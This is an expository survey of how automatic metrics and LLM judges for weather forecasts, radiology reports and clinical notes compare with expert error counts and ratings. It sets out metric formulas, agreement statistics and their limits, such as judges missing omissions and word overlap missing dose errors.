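The *Zephyrus-R1* audit tests the labels by having three meteorologists apply them to 100 pairs of a claim and a report from five forecasting tasks. The meteorologists used the same three definitions as the LLM judges. Two meteorologists chose the same label 46%, 48% or 57% of the time, depending on which two were compared, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.21 and 0.31. With three labels to choose from, this is only a little better than chance.

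Most of the disagreements involved the neutral label, but on 10% to 14% of the claims, one meteorologist chose "supported" where another chose "refuted". The meteorologists only had to compare two short texts, without predicting any weather, so deciding whether one forecast supports another seems hard even for professionals, at least with definitions this loose.

| Comparison | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
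|---|---|---|
| Pairs of meteorologists | 46–57% | 0.21–0.31 |
| GPT-OSS and a single meteorologist | 37–63% | 0.10–0.35 |
| GPT-OSS and the meteorologists' majority | 63% | 0.33 |
| Gemma and the meteorologists' majority | 57% | 0.29 |
| Mistral and the meteorologists' majority | 66% | 0.43 |
| Majority of the three LLMs and the meteorologists' majority | 67% | 0.42 |

The paper concludes that GPT-OSS agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another. The averages support this, with 52% agreement between GPT-OSS and single meteorologists and 50% among the meteorologists. Agreement between the two majorities is higher, at 67%, but there is no human figure to compare it with. A fair comparison would need a second panel of three meteorologists, since taking a majority removes some of the noise on both sides. With 100 claims, the margin of error on the 67% is about nine points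 either way, and probably wider because the claims come from only five weather situations.

GPT-OSS matches the meteorologists' noisy labels as well as the meteorologists themselves do. This means only that replacing one meteorologist with GPT-OSS would not make the labels much worse. The labels could still be wrong, and the experts disagree so much that many of the claims may have no settled answer.

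Disagreements over the neutral label also affect the score. In GPT-OSS's labels for the sample report, four claims are supported, one is refuted and four are neutral. If a stricter reader changed two of the neutral labels to "refuted", precision would fall from 0.80 to 0.57. A neutral label on a reference claim counts as a miss, so a lenient judge raises recall. Over all the reports in the study, GPT-OSS found 20% of the reference claims covered, Mistral 49% and Gemma 68%.

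The three judges agree more on the ranking of the 15 systems than on single reports, for both the rubric and claim F1. Averaging over many reports helps here, as it did for METEOR. The judges' rubric scores correlated at 0.46 to 0.75 on single reports (Spearman's coefficient) and 0.66 to 0.89 on system rankings (Kendall's tau). Gemma and Mistral agree closely on the rubric, while GPT-OSS agrees less with both.

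Rankings that agree this well overall can still differ at the top, where developers usually look. On claim F1, GPT-OSS scores the 27-billion-parameter Zephyrus-R1 model slightly above GPT-5.6-Luna, 0.31 to 0.30. Gemma and Mistral both score GPT-5.6-Luna higher, Gemma by 0.80 to 0.74 and Mistral by 0.66 to 0.62. Zephyrus-R1 was trained on scores from GPT-OSS. The meteorologists labelled single claims and did not compare whole reports, so their audit does not show which of the two systems writes the better forecast.

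## Radiology reports compared with radiologists' error counts

In the weather studies, experts ranked forecasts or labelled single claims. Radiologists have gone further by comparing hundreds of candidate reports (the texts being scored) with reference reports, counting the errors in each candidate, and marking which errors were clinically significant, meaning that they could affect the patient's care. Radiology is the best-documented case because several research groups have published such counts, which anyone can use to check whether a metric gives lower scores to reports with more errors.

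The most widely used counts come from ReXVal, a dataset that Feiyang Yu and colleagues released in 2023. It covers 50 chest X-ray examinations, with four candidate reports for each. Six board-certified radiologists counted errors in six categories: a finding that isn't there, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier examination that the reference report doesn't make, and a missing change since an earlier examination. According to *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026), the candidates are real reports on other patients, not AI-generated ones, and were retrieved because they scored highly on one of four automatic metrics when compared with the reference.

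*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts many of the field's metrics into one software package and releases a larger set of radiologists' error counts. The set covers 624 AI-written reports, three for each of 208 studies, from the systems CheXagent, CheXpert-Plus and MAIRA-2. In 148 studies the reports are findings sections, which describe the image, and in the other 60 they are impressions. The radiologists used ReXVal's error categories and added one for poor grammar.

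### From shared entities to weighted errors

RadGraph F1 compares two reports as graphs of entities (body parts or observations) and the relations between them, which a trained model extracts. In "moderate right pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung), each of the four words is an entity, and there are three relations: "moderate" modifies "effusion", "right" modifies "pleural", and the effusion is located at the pleura. If the candidate puts the effusion on the left, three of the four entities still match (an F1 of 0.75), as do two of the three relations (an F1 of 0.67). The original version of the metric averages the two, so a report that names the wrong side of the chest gets 0.71.

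Later versions are stricter about when an entity counts as matched, and the choice of version can change the score substantially. On one set of findings sections, CheXagent's reports score 27.4, 24.8 or 17.6 out of 100 under the three versions in RadEval. The extraction model's mistakes affect the scores in every version.

GREEN (Generative Radiology Report Evaluation and Error Notation), which Sophie Ostmeier and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to read both reports. The model lists the findings on which they agree, then lists the candidate's errors by category and marks each as significant or insignificant. A formula turns the lists into a score:

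GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

GREEN is close to claim F1. With m matched findings, f false ones and o omitted ones, claim F1 is 2m/(2m + f + o), while GREEN is m/(m + f + o) if all the errors are significant. A report with three matches, one omission and no false findings scores 0.86 on claim F1 and 0.75 on GREEN. Developers have also used GREEN as a reward in training.

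GREEN treats all significant errors alike, so missing a collapsed lung counts as much as missing a small nodule. CRIMSON, a metric by Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), gives each abnormal finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it is not urgent but would change treatment, 0.25 if it has minimal clinical impact, and 0 if it is expected or harmless. Normal findings do not count. The language model GPT-5.2 extracts the findings and assigns the weights, following guidelines written with chest radiologists. It also uses the patient's age and the reason for the examination where available, so calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 for a 75-year-old but can have 0.5 for a 25-year-old.

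A matched finding of weight w earns full credit if its details are right. Each significant error of detail, such as the wrong side or a size that is far off, adds 0.5 to a penalty a, and the credit becomes:

Credit = w × w / (w + a)

The score then combines the total credit C, the total weight E of the false findings, and the total weight W of the reference's findings:

CRIMSON = (C − E) / W

When E exceeds C, the formula changes to −(E − C)/(1 + E − C), which keeps the score above −1. A standard normal report on an abnormal patient scores 0. A draft with a negative score would probably take a radiologist more effort to correct than a blank template would take to fill in. If the reference report is normal, a normal report scores 1.

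Suppose a reference report lists a left tension pneumothorax (an emergency in which trapped air compresses the lung and heart), a moderate right pleural effusion, a correctly placed central line and a tortuous aorta (a common age-related change). The weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so W is 1.75. Suppose also that GREEN's model marks every mistake except the omission of the tortuous aorta as significant and does not count a misplaced finding as a match. The table shows five candidate reports with one mistake each.

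| The candidate's one mistake | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the pneumothorax | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Misses the effusion | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Adds a lung nodule that isn't there | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Misses the tortuous aorta | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Unlike GREEN, CRIMSON distinguishes the missed pneumothorax from the missed effusion. Its treatment of the misplaced pneumothorax is more debatable. Baharoon and colleagues argue that a finding with a wrong detail should keep part of its credit because it still directs the radiologist's attention to the problem. But the penalty for a wrong side is 0.5 for every finding, so an urgent finding keeps two-thirds of its credit and a moderate effusion only half. A report that puts an urgent finding in the wrong lung therefore scores higher than one that misses the effusion.

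GREEN and CRIMSON also treat normal findings differently. If both reports also contained six matching normal findings, such as "the heart is normal in size", and GREEN's model counted them as matches, the score of the candidate that missed the pneumothorax would rise from 0.75 to 0.90 on GREEN and stay at 0.43 on CRIMSON.

### Across patients and within one patient

Xu and colleagues tested the metrics against the radiologists' counts of significant errors in two ways. The pooled analysis compares all 624 candidates with one another. The within-study analysis compares only the three candidates for the same examination, then combines the results. Both use a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties. A useful metric should have a negative tau, because higher scores should go with fewer errors. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. For the within-study analysis,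 the paper lists only the three best metrics.

| Metric | Pooled | Within a study |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.183* | −0.195* |
| ROUGE | −0.038 | |
| BERTScore | −0.027 | −0.160* |
| RadGraph F1 | −0.011 | |
| BLEU | 0.034 | −0.153* |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.074* | |

BERTScore compares words using the numerical vectors a language model assigns them, so "big" can partly match "large". CheXbert F1 checks whether two reports agree on the presence of 14 conditions. In the pooled analysis, BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 are not significantly correlated with the number of errors, and CheXbert F1 gives slightly higher scores to reports with more errors. GREEN tracks errors weakly, with a tau of −0.183. Given two reports with different error counts, it gives the one with fewer errors a higher score about six times in ten. Within a study, BLEU and BERTScore track errors almost as well as GREEN.

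The within-study analysis is the closer match for a developer who runs two systems on the same patients and wants to know which report on each patient is better. A hospital that wants to flag the riskiest of today's drafts has to compare reports on different patients, as the pooled analysis does. That comparison requires a BLEU score to mean the same thing for a healthy chest as for a patient with six abnormalities, which it does not. Short impressions probably make this worse. Many get a BLEU-4 of zero because they share no run of four words with the reference, yet they contain few errors because they contain few statements. BLEU's within-study result also covers only 89 of the 208 studies, against 188 for BERTScore, most likely because BLEU gave all three candidates the same score in many of the others.

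On ReXVal, pooling has the opposite effect on BLEU. Schwartz and colleagues took pairs of candidate reports for the same X-ray and checked how often each metric gave the higher score to the one with fewer errors. BLEU-4 did so 45.1% of the time, which is worse than chance. When they pooled candidates for different patients, BLEU-4 rose to 70.7%, and every other metric that uses a reference report gained at least seven percentage points. This is probably because reports on healthy chests are short and use stock phrases, so they resemble one another and leave little room for error. A very sick patient's report is long and unusual, so a candidate tends to share less of its wording and contain more errors. BLEU scores can therefore track the difficulty of cases across patients without detecting any errors.

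Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON on ReXVal's four sets of 50 candidate reports, with each set retrieved using a different metric. Each report in a set is about a different patient, so the correlations compare reports across patients. The table shows them beside results from Schwartz and colleagues, who compared reports on the same X-ray and counted only false and missing findings. Signs are reversed where necessary so that higher is better.

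| Metric | Kendall's tau across patients, four sets | Kendall's tau, same X-ray | Same-X-ray pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.61–0.71 | 0.48 | 77% |
| GREEN | 0.62–0.70 | 0.40 | 74% |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.41–0.64 | 0.28 | 65% |
| BERTScore | 0.46–0.58 | 0.13 | 58% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.54–0.67 | 0.00 | 50% |
| BLEU | 0.13–0.52 | −0.09 | 45% |

ROUGE-L looks almost as good as GREEN when reports on different patients are compared, but it does no better than chance when the reports are on the same X-ray. GREEN and CRIMSON also do worse on the same X-ray, but their scores still clearly correlate with radiologists' error counts. CRIMSON's lead over GREEN is small. GREEN has a slightly higher tau in two of the four sets, and with 50 reports in each set the confidence intervals overlap widely.

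BLEU fails on reports of the same X-ray here but succeeds within studies in *RadEval*, probably because the candidate reports differ. ReXVal's were all chosen for being close to the reference in some way, one of them by BLEU itself, so BLEU has to distinguish between reports that are already similar. The *RadEval* candidates come from three AI systems, and a weak system may get both the wording and the findings wrong.

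### Counting findings without checking them

If longer reports contain more errors, a metric could correlate with error counts just by measuring length. According to Schwartz and colleagues, report length alone has a tau of 0.546 with the radiologists' error count in ReXVal, about the same as BERTScore's tau across patients.

Huang, Yang and colleagues tested this worry with a baseline in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (September 2026). Their finding count splits the candidate and reference reports into single findings and adds the two totals, without checking whether any finding is correct. They compared it with other metrics on the 624 *RadEval* reports and on RadEvalX, a set of 100 AI-written chest X-ray reports for which two radiologists agreed on error counts. The table gives each metric's Kendall's tau with the total number of errors, where higher is again better.

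| Measure | RadEvalX | *RadEval* reports |
|---|---|---|
| Finding count | 0.288 | 0.261 |
| BERTScore | 0.107 | 0.034 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.227 | 0.014 |
| GREEN | 0.448 | 0.180 |
| Jev, one question per finding | 0.573 | 0.398 |

On the *RadEval* reports, counting findings scores higher than GREEN, RadGraph F1 and BERTScore, although its interval overlaps with GREEN's. On RadEvalX, GREEN scores higher than the count. For clinically significant errors alone, the count's score falls to 0.123 on RadEvalX and 0.209 on the *RadEval* reports, where GREEN scores 0.193.

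Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In this claim pipeline, it receives one finding and the full text of the other report, and returns the probabilities that the report supports the finding, contradicts it or does not address it. The score adds up the probabilities that the reference contradicts or does not address each of the candidate's findings, and that the candidate does not address each of the reference's findings. This sum estimates the number of errors, so longer reports tend to have higher scores. Checking the findings accounts for the score's lead over the finding count, which is 0.285 on RadEvalX and 0.137 on the *RadEval* reports.

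Dividing by report length removes much of the advantage. On a random sample of 200 *RadEval* reports, a seven-question version of the Jev pipeline had a tau of 0.320 when it added up discrepancies and 0.111 when it turned the same judgments into an F1 score. On RadEvalX, tau fell only from 0.582 to 0.561. GREEN also divides, which probably explains part of its weak correlation with the raw counts. Baharoon and colleagues found a similar pattern on ReXVal, where CRIMSON's weighted error total had a higher tau (0.77–0.80) than its final score (0.61–0.71).

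An error total is not necessarily the better measure of quality, since a report with three errors among thirty findings is arguably better than one with two errors among three. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) shows that which measure agrees better with radiologists depends on what they were asked to record. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the sum of GREEN's error counts had a tau of 0.561 with the radiologists' error counts on the *RadEval* findings sections, compared with 0.332 for the GREEN score. On RaTE-Eval, where experts rated each report from 0 to 5, the GREEN score correlated better, with a tau of 0.420 compared with 0.197 for the sum.

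Comparing candidate reports for the same examination removes some of the effect of size. In this comparison, the finding count's result fell to 0.101 on the *RadEval* reports and Jev's fell to 0.205. The finding count's result stays above zero because the three candidates still differ in length.

### Thirty cases and a second opinion

Baharoon and colleagues built RadJudge to test whether a metric penalizes serious errors more than trivial ones, which an error count does not show. It has 30 cases, three in each of ten categories. In each case the metric scores two or more candidate reports. It passes if it puts them in the order that three chest radiologists agreed on or, where the radiologists saw no difference, if it scores them within 0.01 of each other. Some cases compare a report that omits an urgent finding with one that contains a harmless false finding. Others change the patient's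 age, reword a report, or pad it with normal findings.

CRIMSON passed all 30 test cases. GREEN passed 10, CheXbert F1 8, BERTScore 6, RadGraph F1 5, BLEU 4 and ROUGE-L 2. The same team built CRIMSON and the test, and the test's categories closely follow CRIMSON's design, including patient context, normal findings, partial credit and clinical significance. The other metrics do not use the patient's age or the reason for the examination, so they were unlikely to pass the three context cases. The result shows that CRIMSON applies the rules its designers wrote with chest radiologists, and that the older metrics do not follow those rules.

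In RadPref, a fairer test, three chest radiologists rated two candidate reports for each of 100 reference reports, from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the reference). The difference between CRIMSON's scores for the two candidates matched the difference between the radiologists' ratings better than any other metric's did, and almost as closely as the radiologists agreed with each other.

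Bologna and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They ran CRIMSON and GREEN with three judge models on the *RadEval* findings sections and on RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of imaging and 22 body regions. CRIMSON had the lower tau in all six comparisons. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its tau was 0.201 against GREEN's 0.293 on the *RadEval* reports, and 0.295 against 0.432 on RaTE-Eval. CRIMSON's guidelines cover only chest X-rays, which could explain its lower tau on RaTE-Eval but not on the *RadEval* reports. None of the three judges was GPT-5.2, the model for which Baharoon and colleagues built CRIMSON, so its long instructions may have suited them less well. Whatever the reason, a metric that consists of a prompt and a model has to be tested with the two together.

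Bologna and colleagues also tried asking the judge for an overall accuracy score along with its error counts, a method they call VERT. It beat GREEN with all three models on both datasets, by 0.02 to 0.08. Letting the judge reason longer did not reliably help. With Claude Opus, GREEN's tau on RaTE-Eval fell from 0.441 without reasoning to 0.200 at the highest reasoning setting.

### CT scans and six hospitals

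Reports on CT scans are longer than X-ray reports and use a wider vocabulary. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) tested eight metrics on chest CT reports from seven AI models. For each model they picked the 25 reports on which the metrics disagreed most, and clinical experts rated these 175 reports. GREEN had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the ratings, and RadGraph F1 had 0.53. The overlap metrics and BERTScore had correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. CRG, a metric designed for CT reports, had a negative correlation.

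Choosing the reports on which the metrics disagree most makes the gaps between metrics easier to see, but it also exaggerates them. If eight metrics disagree strongly, some must be wrong, so the weaker ones would probably look better on ordinary reports. Two reviewers did the rating, with a second opinion only on ambiguous cases, so the reliability of the ratings is unknown.

The same study measured how the metrics respond to harmless and harmful changes. For the harmless changes, a language model rephrased the generated reports, with instructions to keep the clinical meaning. The overlap metrics and BERTScore fell by 1% to 49%, depending on the metric and the model that had written the reports. Changes in RadGraph F1 ranged from −42% to +69%. GREEN and CRG changed least. Stability under rewording is necessary for a good metric, but not sufficient. CRG is stable because it compares only which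 conditions are present or absent, yet its scores correlated negatively with the experts' ratings.

For the harmful changes, Sharma and colleagues had the language model insert one, two or many errors into the reference reports, then compared each altered report with the original. One error lowered GREEN by 0.08, roughly what its formula gives when one finding in twelve is wrong. Two errors lowered it by 0.13 and many errors by 0.61. RadGraph F1 fell by 0.09, 0.16 and 0.40 respectively, while BERTScore fell by only about 0.02 even with many errors. Nobody checked whether the model had inserted the errors it was asked to insert.

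Writing style also varies between hospitals. In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) collected 240 chest X-ray reports, 40 each from hospitals in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon. The Taiwanese reports used abbreviations such as "Rt" for "right", and the German ones, translated by machine, contained odd words such as "delineable". GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, the American collection that supplies much of the field's training data, and then inserted a few errors to make a candidate report. The researchers scored each candidate against both the hospital's original report and the error-free rewrite. These two references were meant to have identical medical content, so a good metric should give the candidate the same score against either one.

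Six of the seven metrics (BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1, a CheXbert score and two composite scores) gave significantly better scores at every hospital when the reference was written in the candidate's own style. BERTScore shifted most consistently. The exception was FineRadScore, which used GPT-4 to count the lines of the candidate that needed correction. GPT-4 had also done the rewriting and inserted the errors, which may have helped FineRadScore.

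The 2024 study's judge is long out of date, but the problem the study found is with older metrics that researchers still report. An AI system trained on American reports and tested in Beirut would score lower on them because of its style, and the hospital could mistake this for lower accuracy.

### Where LLM judges miscount

GREEN, CRIMSON and VERT all rely on a language model to find the errors. Bologna and colleagues compared the models' error counts with radiologists' counts on the *RadEval* findings sections, using reports with 1 to 12 significant errors. Most combinations of model and prompt overcounted when the radiologists had found fewer than six errors and undercounted when they had found more. GPT-4.1 mini with the VERT prompt came closest to the radiologists' counts, ahead of newer models such as GPT-5.

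Part of this pattern could come from variation in the radiologists' counts. When a radiologist's count is unusually high, some of the excess is probably due to chance or strictness, so even an unbiased judge would find fewer errors on average. The reverse holds for unusually low counts.

To get around this, the researchers planted a known number of errors. GPT-4.1 added one, two or three false findings to reports from RaTE-Eval, or removed one, two or three real ones. The same model then rejected implausible changes, and an expert who read 100 of the altered reports found six implausible. The judges found most of the false findings but undercounted the missing ones whenever there was more than one. For GPT-4.1 mini, tau between the planted and detected numbers was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for missing ones.

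An omission is harder to detect because the judge has to check the reference for findings that are missing from the candidate. A judge that misses omissions would rate a system that leaves out uncertain findings more favorably than a radiologist would.

Huang and colleagues used ReXErr, a public set of sentences with planted errors, to test which changes the judge Jev catches. They gave Jev 8,723 altered sentences and 10,790 unaltered ones, each with the original report. They measured AUROC, the chance that Jev rates a randomly chosen altered sentence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

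| Planted change | AUROC | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | 0.984 | 89% |
| Present finding turned into an absent one | 0.977 | 92% |
| Wrong severity | 0.975 | 85% |
| False finding | 0.947 | 84% |
| Wrong name of a device | 0.923 | 67% |
| Typing error | 0.562 | 3% |

A test of factual correctness does not need to catch typing errors, although they can occasionally change the meaning. The figures for medical errors are high, whereas Jev's tau on the *RadEval* reports is 0.398. The two statistics are not on the same scale, but the gap suggests that spotting one clear change in a sentence is much easier than matching a radiologist's error count for a whole report, where findings overlap and someone has to decide which differences to count as errors.

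Some pipelines try to prevent the crudest scoring mistakes with rules. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model rewrite both reports as single findings and pair those that agree. The model is told not to pair statements that contradict each other, so "effusion" gets no credit against "no effusion", however similar the words. Fixed code then computes an F1 score in which abnormal findings carry 90% of the weight. The researchers made five progressively worse versions of each of 2,448 real reports, and RadSEM ranked all five correctly for 81.9% of the reports. In 597 of 599 further cases, it gave a higher score to a rewording with the same meaning than to one with the opposite meaning. Both tests use deliberately altered reports rather than an AI system's own mistakes.

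### Scoring against the image

Every metric so far needs a reference report. A hospital that uses AI to draft reports has no reference when it needs the score, because the radiologist has not written one yet. Comparing the texts also cannot reveal a fracture that both the reference and the candidate miss. RadRef, published in November 2026, checks the candidate report against the X-ray.

It works through a list of 69 chest findings. For each one, a vision-language model called MedGemma-27B answers two opposite questions about the image: "Is the finding present?" and "Is the chest free of it?" Asking both ways cancels out a tendency to say yes. If p and a are the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions, the model's belief that the finding is present is:

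I = (p + 1 − a) / 2

A second model writes five free descriptions of the image, and if the share that mention the finding exceeds I, that share replaces it. A language model then reads the candidate report and records whether it asserts each finding, denies it or leaves it out. The points are:

- asserted: I − 0.75
- denied: 0.25 − I
- not mentioned: 0

In an example from the paper, the belief was 0.80 for a pleural effusion, 0.36 for a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), and 0.02 for a pneumothorax. Asserting the effusion adds 0.05 points, asserting the widening subtracts 0.39, and denying the pneumothorax adds 0.23. RadRef weights the points by the model's confidence and by the finding's relevance to the reason for the examination, adds them up, and divides by the highest possible total for that X-ray. The radiologist's report scored 0.20, and the AI system's report, which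 missed the effusion and asserted the widening, scored 0.04.

On ReXVal, RadRef put 73.1% of pairs of reports on the same X-ray in the right order without using a reference report, close to GREEN's 73.9% and CRIMSON's 76.9%. That figure excludes the 38% of pairs that RadRef scored equally, and counting those as half right lowers it to 64.3%. RadRef did relatively well on missing findings, with 70.2% against GREEN's 68.5%.

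The score's accuracy depends on the model that looks at the image. When the researchers replaced MedGemma-27B with the smaller MedGemma-4B, agreement fell to 43.3%. Even with the larger model, 23.4% of radiologists' own reports in a separate sample of 500 studies scored below zero, worse than an empty report. Some of those reports may have been wrong, but the researchers did not have anyone review the cases. RadRef also ignores a finding's side, severity and change over time. Unlike GREEN and CRIMSON, it does not penalise a report for putting an effusion on the wrong side.

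Schwartz and colleagues also had two board-certified radiologists check 100 AI-written and 100 radiologist-written reports directly against the X-rays. The radiologists agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation (0 for no consistency, 1 for perfect consistency) was 0.21 for one reader's error count and 0.35 for the average of the two. When judging which of two reports on the same image missed more, the readers had a tau of 0.386 with each other, and RadRef had a tau of 0.295 with their average.

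Two readers counted the false findings in the AI-written reports. The second reader's counts put pairs of reports in the same order as the first reader's for 71.0% of pairs, while the first reader's counts reproduced the second reader's order for 57.5%. The two figures differ because each leaves out pairs to which the reader being predicted gave equal counts. CRIMSON, which had the benefit of a reference report, matched the first reader on 75.8% of pairs and the second on 76.0%.

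## Consultation notes and long-document summaries, where word overlap does better

Consultation notes and summaries of long documents restate what people said or wrote, whereas forecasts describe maps and radiology reports describe images. Good notes and summaries tend to keep the source's terms. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* still scores notes by ROUGE-1 recall because drugs, findings and diagnoses usually appear in exact words. The evidence for overlap metrics is strongest in these two settings, though it is much better for measuring omissions and editing effort than for detecting wrong statements.

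### Five doctors correct the drafts

*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis et al., 2022) compared 18 automatic metrics with evaluations by five general practitioners (GPs). Each GP listened to the same 57 mock consultations, each about ten minutes long, and corrected five draft notes for each while a program timed the work. The GPs then listed every incorrect statement and omission in each draft. Four of the drafts came from language models that the researchers had trained on real consultations. The fifth was the consulting doctor's own note, though the GPs did not know this. The notes covered only the patient's account of the problem, not the examination, diagnosis or plan.

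The models' drafts averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions, and took 136 seconds to correct. The doctors' own notes averaged 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions, and took 97 seconds to correct.

One of the metrics was Levenshtein distance, or edit distance: the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. It uses no dictionary or language model. The table compares it with other metrics using Spearman's coefficient, where higher is better. The researchers had three possible references: the consulting doctor's note, the GP's corrected version of the draft, and the notes the GP took while listening. The two error columns use whichever reference gave the best score.

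| Metric | Editing time, doctor's note as reference | Editing time, corrected draft as reference | Incorrect statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| METEOR | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
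| Matching medical concepts | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Number of sentences in the draft | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

Edit distance predicted editing time better than BERTScore, which relies on a language model, and better than a metric that matches terms from a clinical dictionary. The choice of reference mattered even more than the metric. When the reference is the GP's corrected draft, edit distance measures how much the GP changed, so a high correlation with editing time is almost guaranteed. A hospital also cannot use that reference to predict editing time, because the corrected draft exists only after the editing is done.

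With the doctor's own note as the reference, edit distance still did better than counting the draft's sentences (0.55 against 0.41), but ROUGE-1 did worse than counting. The 0.55 is probably too high, because the doctor's note was also one of the five drafts. It matched the reference perfectly and was quick to correct on average.

In the error columns, sentence count predicted incorrect statements about as well as most of the metrics did, because longer drafts contain more of them. Only ROUGE-L precision, which penalises extra words in the draft, such as a statement the GP deleted, was clearly better. Omissions hardly depend on the draft's length, but edit distance, METEOR and ROUGE-L recall all reached about 0.70 for them. Recall penalises missing words, such as a fact the GP had to add.

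Editing time also depended more on omissions (0.78) than on incorrect statements (0.60). Moramarco and colleagues suggest that typing in a missing sentence takes longer than deleting a wrong one.

The GPs did not agree closely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 for both editing time and incorrect statements, and 0.37 for omissions, where some GPs wanted everything on record and others only the main points. The researchers averaged the five GPs' judgments before computing the correlations, which removes some of this noise.

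### Omissions in a second set of notes

*An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2023) tested 21 metrics on seven sets of clinical texts in which trained annotators had marked the errors. On 54 consultation notes of about 200 words, ROUGE-1 recall had a Pearson correlation of −0.84 with the omission rate, so notes with higher recall tended to leave out fewer facts. Its correlation with the rate of hallucinated facts (facts with no basis in the conversation) was −0.39. On 400 much shorter summaries, the correlations were −0.60 for omissions and 0.02 for hallucinations.

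Part of this result follows from the definitions of omission rate and ROUGE recall, which both measure how much of the same reference is missing. The reference notes also began as drafts by a summarisation model, which the researchers say makes word overlap with generated notes more likely.

The correlation was much weaker in the larger datasets, which contain more than 9,000 note sections. Annotators of these datasets highlighted wrong phrases and missing information instead of counting facts, and ROUGE-1 recall correlated with omissions at only −0.15 to −0.21. The strong correlation therefore comes mainly from a few hundred texts.

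### One prescription, written four ways

This example shows why word overlap can track omissions and editing effort but miss a dangerous error. Suppose the reference note reads: "Patient has no known drug allergies and takes metoprolol 25 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation." Metoprolol slows the heart. The table shows scores for four versions of the sentence.

| Version | Reference words matched | ROUGE-1 recall | Edit distance |
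|---|---|---|---|
| "Patient has no known drug allergies." | 6 of 16 | 0.38 | 63 |
| "NKDA. Takes metoprolol 25 mg twice daily for AF." | 7 of 16 | 0.44 | 59 |
| The reference with 250 mg in place of 25 mg | 15 of 16 | 0.94 | 1 |
| The reference without the word "no" | 15 of 16 | 0.94 | 3 |

The version without the prescription is missing ten words, so its recall drops sharply and a doctor would have to type them back in. Recall, edit distance and editing time all depend on how much text is missing, so they are correlated.

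The wrong dose is ten times too high but differs from the reference by one character. The version without "no" records allergies the patient doesn't have. A doctor could fix either mistake in a second, or miss it and spend no time on it, so editing time would not show how serious it was.

The abbreviated version is correct (NKDA stands for "no known drug allergies" and AF for atrial fibrillation), but it scores nearly as badly as the omission. Overlap works best when the reference and the generated notes use the same style, so that a missing word usually means a missing fact.

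Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, found the same weakness in complete notes. The researchers, who work for the note-writing company Suki AI, planted one defect at a time in up to 40 reference notes from ACI-Bench, a public set of doctor–patient conversations, and scored each damaged note against its original. Changing the patient's sex lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.004, removing a qualifying phrase lowered it by 0.007, and inventing a normal examination finding lowered it by 0.016. Deleting 15% of the words at random lowered it by 0.081.

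LLM judges that each looked for one kind of defect did much better. They found the changed sex in all 30 notes, the invented finding in all 40 and the missing phrase in 30 of 36. These results depend on the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Next caught none of the invented findings when given a narrowly worded question about them.

The judges also find planted defects more easily than the ones clinicians identify in real notes. For content in the wrong section, the judges' flags had a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.13 against clinicians' labels.

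### Checking a note against the conversation

An LLM judge can check a note against the transcript, so it does not need a reference note. This is an advantage because reference notes contain many errors. Gupta and colleagues had clinicians check the 40 ACI-Bench notes against their transcripts. In the final labels, 32 of the notes contained at least one hallucinated sentence, and all 40 left out at least one fact they should have included.

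Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 53 of the doctors' notes from the 57 consultations that Moramarco and colleagues had used, and found an average of 10.7 significant discrepancies per note. The GPs had found about five errors per note in 2022, but they checked only the patient's account and did not expect a note to record everything.

Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for the AI evaluation company Composo, then tested whether judges detect omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. The flawed note left out a fact from the conversation in 298 pairs and had an added or altered statement in the other 202. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the version without the error, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements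 and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

Overlap metrics behave in almost the opposite way. An omission gives a judge no statement to check, and judges also undercounted missing findings in radiology reports. ROUGE recall measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the generated text, so it registers omissions by matching words alone.

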